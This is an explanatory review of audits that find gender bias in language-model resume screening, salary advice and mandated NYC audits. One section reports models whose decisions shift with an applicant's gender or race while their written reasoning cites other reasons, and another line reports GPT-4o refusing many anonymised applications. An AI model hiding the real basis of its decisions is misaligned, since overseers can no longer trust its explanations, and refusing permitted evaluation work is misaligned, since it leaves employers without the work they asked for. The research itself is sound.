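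The best argument for testing equal applicants is that employers often have to choose between them. If twelve applicants are about equally good and there are ten interview places, the choice of whom to reject will depend on something other than merit. In the numerical example, men win only slightly more often overall, but they win every tie. An employer could have the software report ties and then draw lots, but many systems have to produce a ranking.

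Real finalists have different resumes, though, even when they are equally qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by rewording a full resume without changing the qualifications, then adding signs of race and gender. The nine models they tested, which included Llama-3.1, did not reliably call a tie even when allowed to. For software engineering jobs, some models favoured women, although Llama-3.1 had associated coding with men when it was given no resumes. The associations a model shows without resumes may therefore be a poor guide to which of two similar finalists it will choose.

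## Audits in which language models favour women

Most audits that gave language models full resumes to judge have found a small preference for women. This preference appears in models from several companies and in both English and Japanese. Gao and colleagues also found that a model from 2023 favoured men, and they concluded that the bias had reversed between generations of models. That conclusion is doubtful, because other audits found that the same model favoured women.

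### Scores for near-identical applicants

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT and later added models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. They created about 361,000 fictitious resumes with random work experience, education and skills, and added names that signalled gender and race. Five models scored the resumes from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was about 0.45 points.

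About a third of that difference between the sexes comes from low scores for Black men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. Women therefore averaged 0.301 points above White men, while Black and White men together averaged 0.152 points below White men.

A difference of half a point out of a hundred matters to applicants close to a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If the four groups were the same size, women's pass rate would be 2.25 percentage points higher than men's.

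Gaebler and colleagues found a similar preference with real applications. They asked eight models to rate the Texas teaching applicants from 1 to 5, and across the models women scored slightly higher than men with the same application. In further tests on GPT-3.5, women still scored higher when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. But two-thirds of these applicants were women, and human recruiters also tend to favour women in female-dominated jobs, so an audit of teachers alone cannot show whether the models favour women in other work.

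*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction. The researchers labelled resumes "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male", or left them unlabelled, instead of using names, which can also suggest social class. All ten models ranked the female version higher on average, and for seven of them the difference was significant in at least one industry.

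Wang and colleagues also cut the resumes to as little as a tenth of their length. If the models had used gender to guess missing information, the gap should have changed as the resumes got shorter. The gap did not change significantly in eight of the ten models, which suggests that giving a model more information about applicants may not remove its preference.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American resumes to the standard Japanese format and submitted each one under 12 male and 12 female names. Resumes with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the clearest preference for women, DeepSeek-V3 showed a weaker one, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. The models also rated women higher for fitting into Japanese workplace culture. Models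 that had learned local hiring patterns might have favoured men instead, since women hold only about 11 percent of management positions in Japan. However, the resumes still described American careers, which makes the experiment a weaker test of Japanese hiring than of the effect of the Japanese language.

### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found a much larger gap by asking models to choose between two applicants. The experiment covered 22 models and 70 professions, with ten job descriptions per profession. Each model read a job description and two CVs for that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

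A model that judges only the CVs will choose the same one when the names are swapped, and so pick one man and one woman. A model that always picks the first candidate will also split its choices evenly. Any departure from an even split, beyond chance, therefore shows an effect of the names. The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of about 30,700 decisions, 13.8 points more than the man. All 22 models significantly favoured women. Women also led in all 70 professions, although the lead was not significant for carpenters.

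The order of the applicants mattered about twice as much as their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time and the second 36.5 percent, a gap of 27 points. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured the first candidate. Software that listed applicants alphabetically would therefore favour Adams over Young. This order effect would favour one sex only if men or women tended to be listed first.

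A strong preference for the candidate listed first can also hide a gender preference. A model that always picks that candidate will show no gender gap in a test that lists men and women first equally often, even if it would favour women when order had no influence. The 13.8-point gap may therefore understate how strongly some models associate women with being the better candidate.

When the models rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and the difference was not significant for any single model. This is compatible with the larger gap when they chose between two CVs, because a tiny preference can decide the choice between similar CVs while barely changing their scores.

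Rozado's CVs and job descriptions also came from language models. The CVs probably differed less from one another than real applications do, which would make gender more likely to decide the result. Adding pronouns slightly raised an applicant's chance of being chosen over one without them, to 53 percent, whereas Kline and colleagues found signs that pronouns lowered contact rates among human employers.

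### Thirteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues asked for a decision on one applicant at a time. They took about 6,000 entry-level American job ads and wrote profiles modelled on the resumes that Kline and colleagues had sent to large employers. Each prompt contained the employer, job title and location, followed by the applicant's name, education and work history. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, with no explanation. The researchers tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs each:

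| Model | Share of applicants advanced | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Callback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 499 | 586 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 |
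| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |

Each gap is the difference between the two counts, divided by 48,048. For Claude 3 Haiku, that is (1,137 − 3,926) ÷ 48,048, or 5.80 points in favour of women. Ten of the twelve models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured women. The smallest of those gaps, for Gemma-4-31B, is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

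Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap was large enough to concern a regulator. It advanced about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.8 percentage points implies rates of roughly 22 percent for men and 28 percent for women. Its impact ratio is therefore about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92 percent of men and 90 percent of women, a ratio of 0.98.

Some models were inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B gave the man and the woman different answers in 6,600 pairs, but favoured the woman in only 53 percent of them. Most of these differences must have come from something other than a preference for women, such as reactions to particular names.

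GPT-oss-120b advanced 45 percent of applicants in this experiment but only 13 percent in a parallel experiment on race, which used the same prompt and the same kind of profile. Gao and colleagues do not explain the gap. The comparison within each pair is still valid, but the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

### Did the bias reverse?

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between model generations, from favouring men in 2023 to favouring women or neither sex from 2024 onwards, but they tested only one 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, including others from 2023 such as Claude 2, and found that women were favoured across the group.

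Results for GPT-3.5 itself conflict. Wang and colleagues report that Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, also found that it favoured men's names, and that Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable gender gap. Three other audits found that it favoured women:

| Audit | Signal of gender | Answer requested | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points |
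| Armstrong and colleagues | Name | Evaluation of a resume | Men ahead |
| VoxDev | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 points on the scale |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Name, title and pronouns | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women slightly ahead |
| Wang and colleagues | A line stating gender | Score from 0 to 10 | Women ahead in all three industries |

Differences between the versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released could explain some of the disagreement, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two resume audits of the same version, one that found extensive gender and racial bias and one that found neither.

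Names produced results in both directions, so the way the audits signalled gender does not explain the difference in results either. Gao and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer, whereas Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary of each applicant before the rating, but women stayed ahead when Gaebler and colleagues removed the summary. Gao and colleagues also used profiles shorter than real resumes, but when Wang and colleagues shortened the resumes in their own audit, GPT-3.5's preference for women did not change significantly.

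The cut-off is a more promising explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of Gao and colleagues' applicants, so the gender gap depended on which of the weakest applicants it rejected. With a cut-off of 80 in An and colleagues' audit, only 35 percent would pass, so the gap would depend on stronger applicants. The model could favour men among weak applicants and women among strong ones. Giving GPT-3.5 the same profiles and asking for both a score and a yes-or-no decision could test this.

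Not all models from 2024 fit the claimed reversal. Llama-3.1-8B favoured women by 0.84 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, but it chose men more often when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made it pick between applicants without resumes. The direction of a model's bias can therefore depend on the task as well as on its release date.

There is somewhat better evidence that the preference for women has shrunk since 2024. Among OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Among Anthropic's, the preference fell from 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku to 0.41 in Claude Haiku 4.5. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* also reports less gender and racial bias in recent models, although bias based on educational background remained. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in any of these audits, clearly favoured women on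 the Japanese resumes.

### Post-training as a possible cause

Many of the researchers suspect that the preference for women comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond and what to avoid. Internet text contains stereotypes that could lead a model to favour men, but if developers reward the model for avoiding sexist answers, it might learn to favour women instead of ignoring gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer this as a hypothesis and say the cause is unclear. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* also raises the possibility of overcorrection and warns against treating the result as a "fairness fix".

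Post-training could explain why models from competing companies lean the same way, since they all go through some form of it. But the companies also train their models on similar text, which could be the cause instead. Rozado leaves both possibilities open.

Gao and colleagues report that models that favour Black applicants also tend to favour women, as one would expect if developers had tried to correct both biases at once. But this pattern depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In their published figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, a stronger preference for Black applicants did not go with a stronger preference for women.

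Hoffstedde and colleagues note that the three commercial Western models, which they describe as extensively post-trained, favoured women more than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did. They acknowledge that this does not establish the cause. The models also rank differently in Gao and colleagues' audit. There, a later DeepSeek model had one of the largest gaps, and Gemini-2.5-flash had none, although it clearly favoured women on the Japanese resumes.

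Post-training is a plausible explanation for the preference for women, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial because all of these audits tested finished models. A direct test would give the same resumes to one model before and after post-training. If the preference appeared only afterwards, that would strongly support the explanation.

### Preferences missing from the written reasoning

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen resumes from information technology workers and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no gender or racial gap. When the prompt included details about a real company or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring women over men and Black candidates over White ones.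 The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Karvonen and Marks also found that asking a model to explain its decisions does not work well as a way to catch bias.

The company details included descriptions of workplace culture from public careers pages. Meta's description included the phrase "people from all backgrounds", which might have prompted a model to favour under-represented groups. Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases from Meta's text, but the gaps stayed about the same size, so the phrases were probably not the cause.

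Researchers looked for any mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected women and Black candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 resumes changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but it gave other reasons for those decisions and never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to look for bias by race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model reads a sample of resumes and suggests features that might affect a decision. It then writes each resume with and without the feature, and the model under test decides on both versions. If the feature changes significantly more decisions in one direction than the other, the program checks the tested model's written reasoning. It reports a hidden bias if the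 tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs in which its decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 applications for a software engineering job. Five had a hidden preference for women of about 3 to 5 percentage points, and none had a hidden preference for men. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden gender bias by this definition, partly because it discussed applicants' demographics so openly that the program excluded most of the gender tests. To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to be biased in a separate loan-approval task. The program detected 85 percent of these planted biases and correctly excluded all the ones the model stated openly.

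These results are for software engineering, which is mostly male, so it is unlikely that language models favour women only in female-dominated jobs such as teaching. But the experiment used only one job description, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that they did not test how the preference varies between occupations.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) audited three current models, with more reassuring results. It first confirmed that the models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, since a model that ignored the resumes would also show no gender gap. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding language about cultural fit, but the gender and race gaps stayed very small.

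Karvonen and Marks had found larger gaps when the prompt included text about company culture. Newer models may be less sensitive to such text, or the two audits may have used it differently. Either way, employers would need to test the model with their own prompts.

### Hiding names and editing the model

The simplest way to remove the gender gap is to hide the applicant's name. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and used each label equally often for men and women, the gap disappeared, as it had to, because nothing in the CVs then indicated gender. In an earlier version, men were always Candidate A, and the models chose Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time, so the labels replaced the preference for women with a slight advantage for men.

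Hiding names also eliminated nearly all of the gap in Japan, where an instruction to ignore gender had made no significant difference. Without names, the male and female versions were again identical, so the result is little evidence of how well hiding names would work on real resumes, which contain other clues to gender.

In the Japanese experiment, the software that hid the names replaced each one with a placeholder for a private person, and GPT-4o then unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42 percent of the applications. An employer who hides names therefore needs to check that the model still assesses every applicant.

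Karvonen and Marks tried a different repair, which changes how the model processes gender. When a language model processes text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers called an activation. The researchers gave the model short invented scenarios about men and women and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to gender. They found a direction for race in the same way.

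They rescaled each direction to account for how much the numbers normally vary, then gave it a length of 1. When the model reads a resume, the edit moves each activation along the gender direction to the midpoint between the male and female averages:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *v*′ is the edited activation, and *u* is the gender direction. The dot product *v* · *u* measures how far *v* lies along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint.

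Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the midpoint is 3. A resume with a man's name produces the activation (5, 2), and the same resume with a woman's name produces (3.8, 0.4). These measure 4.6 and 2.6 along the gender direction. The edit moves both to the midpoint by subtracting 1.6 times the direction from the man's activation and adding 0.4 times the direction to the woman's. Both become (4.04, 0.72), so the later steps of the model receive the same input for both resumes.

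In a real model the two versions would not match perfectly, because a name also affects the activation in other ways. The researchers therefore applied the edit at every layer and to every piece of text. In four open-weight models, the edit usually reduced the bias to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5 points. It also reduced racial bias when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, which suggests that such edits can work on some proxies that remain after an employer hides names.

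The edit had little effect on the general abilities of two models. On a standard knowledge test, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5. Gemma-3 12B had a more serious loss of 3.7 points. A cruder edit, which set the gender and race directions to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Making this repair requires the ability to run the model and change its activations, so an employer that uses Claude or GPT through the developer's service would have to rely on the developer to do it. Karvonen and Marks tested the repair on resumes from a single field, generally without detailed job descriptions, so it is uncertain how well it would work in a complete screening system.

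## Gender gaps by occupation: the 2026 PNAS experiment

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University published an experiment in which six language models wrote resumes for men and women and then scored them. Across 98 occupations, men and women scored almost the same on average. But women scored lower than men in occupations where few women work, and higher in those where most workers are women. The models also suggested slightly lower pay for women. These gaps are small and come from simulated hiring, but an audit that reported only average scores would have missed them.

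### Models that write and then score

Most screening audits start from a finished resume and change the applicant's gender. The Bocconi study, *Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), starts earlier, when a language model writes the resume. In an early version, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) pointed to the growing number of websites that write CVs for job seekers or screen them for employers. Language models may therefore both write and screen the same applicant's CV.

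The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The models wrote 35,280 resumes in English for occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per occupation from each model. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender and kept the rest of the request the same. They then had the models score each applicant's suitability for the job and suggest a salary.

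The team had registered its plan in May 2024. The registration, also titled *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), listed three conditions: the model would be told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. Registering a plan makes it harder for researchers to pick the most striking comparison after seeing the data. However, the public part of this plan does not specify how the team would group the occupations, and the main result depends on that grouping.

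### What the models wrote for women and men

The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. To test how much the wording revealed gender, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references. They then trained a separate program to predict from the remaining text whether a model had been writing for a man or a woman. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing if the two groups were equal in size.

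Real resumes also contain proxies for gender, as Parasurama and Sedoc found at American IT firms, but real men and women have different hobbies, attend different colleges, and may describe the same work differently. The Bocconi resumes did not describe real people, and the researchers had assigned gender at random, so the models must have created the difference. If an applicant's own draft gave no hint of gender, asking a model to improve it could add one.

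The 81 percent figure probably overstates this risk for applicants who give the model a full account of their careers. When the Bocconi researchers supplied detailed information about education and experience, the differences in wording shrank. With less information about an applicant, the model has to generate more details of its own, and these can reflect stereotypes.

Models also invent material when given a complete resume. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, used three open-weight models to rewrite real resumes to match job postings. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences contained something the original did not support. When a pool of 20 candidates was ranked by text similarity, a single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five. Even after the unsupported material was replaced or removed,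 more than a third of the original top five were missing. The experiment did not test gender, but it shows that a model's wording can change who makes a shortlist.

In an experiment described in Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, ChatGPT wrote resumes for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, producing about 20 per name in each occupation and almost 17,300 for each gender. The women's resumes described younger people with less experience than the men's did, and ChatGPT then gave them lower scores. Stanford University (2025) reports that older men received higher ratings. Armstrong and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-3.5 gave women less work experience when it wrote their resumes.

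In the ChatGPT experiment, some of the bias entered when the model invented shorter careers for women. A screening program that then gives a lower score to someone with less experience may be doing what the employer wants, and a name-swap test of the screening step alone would not detect the earlier bias. A real applicant would probably notice if a model removed five years from her work history, but she is less likely to notice if it describes her as friendly and helpful more readily than it would describe a man that way.

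### Separating the wording from the label

A woman's resume could score lower in the Bocconi experiment because the scoring model responded to her stated gender or because it responded to the text, which another request had produced for a woman. To separate these effects, the researchers changed only the stated gender on the same document.

Suppose a model writes one resume for a man and one for a woman, and then scores each of them under both labels:

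| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Text written for a man** | 80 | 78.8 |
| **Text written for a woman** | 79.2 | 78 |

Across each row, where the text is the same, a woman's label lowers the score by 1.2 points. A woman's wording lowers it by 0.8 points when the label is the same, as it is down each column. Comparisons outside an experiment usually set a man's text with a man's label (80) against a woman's text with a woman's label (78), so the 2-point gap combines both effects.

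These scores are invented, but Antipov reports both effects in the study. The models sometimes scored the same document differently when its gender label changed, and the wording they had used for men and women also affected the results.

A conventional name-swap audit would detect only the 1.2-point effect in this example. An employer that hid names and gender would remove those 1.2 points but leave the 0.8 points from the wording. The wording effect could arise because the model gives less weight to helpfulness than to other qualities for a particular job, or because it identifies the text as a woman's and scores it differently.

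### Scores that change direction with the occupation

Women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. Galos and Coppock found a similar pattern among human employers, and Llama-3.1 also showed one when it chose between applicants for Indian job ads.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches artificial intelligence at Toulouse Business School, compared the models to a mirror of the labour market in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study. He also thinks the result explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since opposite effects can average out to almost no bias.

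That explanation works for audits that found no average gap, but it can't explain all the audits that favoured women. Rozado found an advantage for women in every profession tested, and Arcuschin and colleagues found a preference for women even in software engineering, where most workers are men. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) also reports an overall advantage for women across 27 models and 177 occupations.

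Part of the disagreement could come from the resumes. Rozado gave both genders the same text, so women could not be marked down for wording a model had chosen for them. But the Bocconi models also reacted to the label on an identical document, so the resumes don't fully explain the disagreement. How an audit signals gender may matter too. Bot Mutiny reports that names and explicit statements of gender did not always produce the same pattern in the Bocconi study, and results varied between models.

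In December 2024, the Bocconi team (Elass and colleagues) reported that language models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. Their published study still finds a penalty for women in male-dominated occupations, but almost none on average. It used newer models, which may be less biased against women, but a different mix of occupations or scoring method could also have changed the average.

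### How opposite gaps disappear in an average

Suppose an auditor tests a screening program on three jobs, using 100 resumes for each. Every resume goes in once as a man's and once as a woman's:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | +5 points |
| Accountant | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| Nursery nurse | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 | −5 points |
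| **All three** | 145 of 300 | 145 of 300 | 0 |

The overall gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1, although the program treats men and women differently for two of the three jobs. Men would have led by 2.5 points if the auditor had left out the nursery nurses, and women would have led by the same amount if the auditor had left out the electricians instead. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this misleading average more precise.

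The near-zero average in the Bocconi study also depends on its 98 occupations. The study used an average of 360 resumes per occupation, regardless of how many Americans work in each. An average weighted by the number of workers or vacancies could favour either sex.

Opposite gaps can cancel out even when men and women are unevenly divided between jobs, as real applicants are. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to be electricians, and 100 men and 900 women apply to be nursery nurses. At the rates in the table, the program advances 450 men and 45 women for the first job, and 45 men and 450 women for the second. In total, it advances 495 of the 1,000 applications from each sex. But if it had advanced the minority sex in each job at the same rate as the majority, five more women would have advanced as electricians and five more men as nursery nurses.

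In this example the bias makes it harder for people to enter occupations where their sex is scarce, but it does not reduce either sex's total chances of an interview. Women could still lose more than men if the male-dominated jobs paid better, as with Facebook's job ads. Carrasco Farré therefore argues that audits should examine each occupation separately, and Antipov reports that the Bocconi researchers recommend the same at every stage, from writing the resume to the final score.

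Testing each occupation separately takes more data than testing groups of occupations. With 100 resumes per job, a difference of five could easily be due to chance, and an auditor who tests 98 jobs at the usual 5 percent level should expect about five false alarms even if the program is unbiased. Grouping occupations by their share of women, as the Bocconi team did, reduces this problem. But a group average can hide differences between occupations, for instance if a program favours men as electricians and women as mechanics.

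### From a small score gap to a rejection

The researchers also simulated the first round of selection. In occupations where women hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

A score gap of 2.7 percent can have an effect that large because many applicants can have scores close to the cut-off. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, and women's are 2 points lower, from 58 to 98. With a cut-off of 80, half of the men pass but only 45 percent of the women. If the scores were bunched more tightly, from 70 to 90 for men and from 68 to 88 for women, the same 2 points would reduce women's pass rate to 40 percent. A small bias in scores can therefore lead to a considerable gap in pass rates when a language model gives most applicants similar scores.

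With a gap of 4.8 points, the impact ratio would be 0.90 if 50 percent of men passed the screening, but 0.76 if 20 percent did, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

For comparison, in Galos and Coppock's fitted line for human employers, men are about 2 to 3 points ahead where women are less than a tenth of the workforce. Both this gap and the models' gap depend on how selective the employers are, so the fact that the models' gap looks larger is not good evidence that they are more biased than people. The Bocconi experiment also did not measure real rejections. A recruiter might read the resumes just below the cut-off or use information the simulation lacked.

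Carrasco Farré considers the differences small but worries that software could apply the same bias to thousands or millions of applications. A woman who applies for several mechanic's jobs may face the same penalty each time if the employers all use the same model.

### Lower salary suggestions for women

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6 percent less pay for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference could reach about $186, or 3.7 percent. Carrasco Farré points out that these figures are well below the actual pay gap between men and women. But a female applicant will not see the salary the model would have suggested for a man, and if she takes her own figure as a neutral estimate of her worth, she may ask for less in an interview.

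The researchers also replaced the explicit statement of gender with a man's or woman's name. In occupations with wide pay gaps, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women. GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women, so testing only one model would not have shown how all six behaved.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested the advice AI models give people preparing to negotiate. In their first experiment, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. The fictional candidates were marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, aged 35 or 45, and said whether they were men or women. The models gave men higher salary targets than women in every combination of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408.

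The second experiment sent 80,000 requests to four models and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would be about 1 percent and 11 percent of a $150,000 target. The average gap across the models was $5,820, but the researchers relied little on it because it depends on how the models are weighted.

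Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly favoured women when Hoffstedde and colleagues had it score resumes in Japan's standard format. A model can therefore rate women higher as candidates and still advise them to ask for less money. GPT-5.4-mini also advised men to ask for more, whereas the larger GPT 5.4 had tended to favour women in the Bocconi test with names. Those two experiments used different tasks as well as different versions of the model, so either difference could explain the contrast.

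The models also gave women and men different advice on what else to negotiate. In the first experiment, 80 percent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, while 89 percent of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, each model ranked the same 25 employment terms by priority. The models gave significantly higher priority to 10 of them for women, including remote work and parental leave, and to 14 for men, including stock options and help with relocation.

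Born and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. The ratio for parental leave was 2.26. As a rough guide, if parental leave had a 50 percent chance of appearing in the top half of a man's list, it would have about a 69 percent chance in a woman's (2.26 ÷ 3.26). Stock options had a ratio of 0.61, so the same 50 percent chance for a man would correspond to about 38 percent for a woman.

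The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. All four models tended to give men the terms associated with breadwinners and women those associated with caregivers. The correlation between a term's caregiving rating and the priority the models gave men was −0.71.

The prompts did not mention children or preferences, so the models' advice about parental leave or flexible hours was a guess based on gender. The Chinese job boards in effect did the same. Many women may welcome such advice, as may many men, but a negotiation coach could ask about their circumstances and preferences instead of guessing. Neither the Bocconi study nor the one by Born and colleagues measured whether people follow such advice, so its effect on actual pay is unknown.

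### Telling the model to be fair

Telling the model to ignore gender changed little in the Bocconi experiment, and similar instructions had not prevented gaps in the audits by Karvonen and Marks and by Hoffstedde and colleagues. Carrasco Farré finds this worrying because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

Telling the models to favour women, by contrast, raised women's scores too far. According to SMC España, the increase was more than 20 percent, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. Women's scores rose regardless of occupation, so the instruction also widened their lead in jobs where they already scored higher. In the United States, an employer that gave this instruction would risk disparate treatment claims from the men it rejected.

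Giving the model more detail about the applicant's education and experience worked better when it wrote resumes, but the bias in scoring remained. Job seekers can therefore reduce bias in the draft by providing specific facts and checking the result, although they cannot correct the score an employer's model gives the finished resume.

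## Screening tools in use: mandated audits, lawsuits and field experiments

There is much less evidence about the products employers use than about the language models that researchers test. The available figures show little average disadvantage for women. None of the audits published under New York City's hiring law by November 2024 reported an impact ratio below four-fifths for men or women as a whole. A study of four million real applications found large gaps against women in fewer than 2 percent of positions. But both sets of figures leave out many applicants whose gender is unknown and can miss smaller gaps. A lawsuit against Workday now includes claims of sex discrimination, which no court has yet tested against evidence.

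### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

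The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

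Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants and 14 are men, the selection rate is 6 percent for women and 14 percent for men. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

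The law also sets no minimum. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year searching for mandated audits and found 116, posted by 31 organisations. Just over half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

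This is mildly reassuring about large average gaps, but the data behind the audits are poor. In 83 percent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If an audit counts *a* women, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown sex, women's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

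*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

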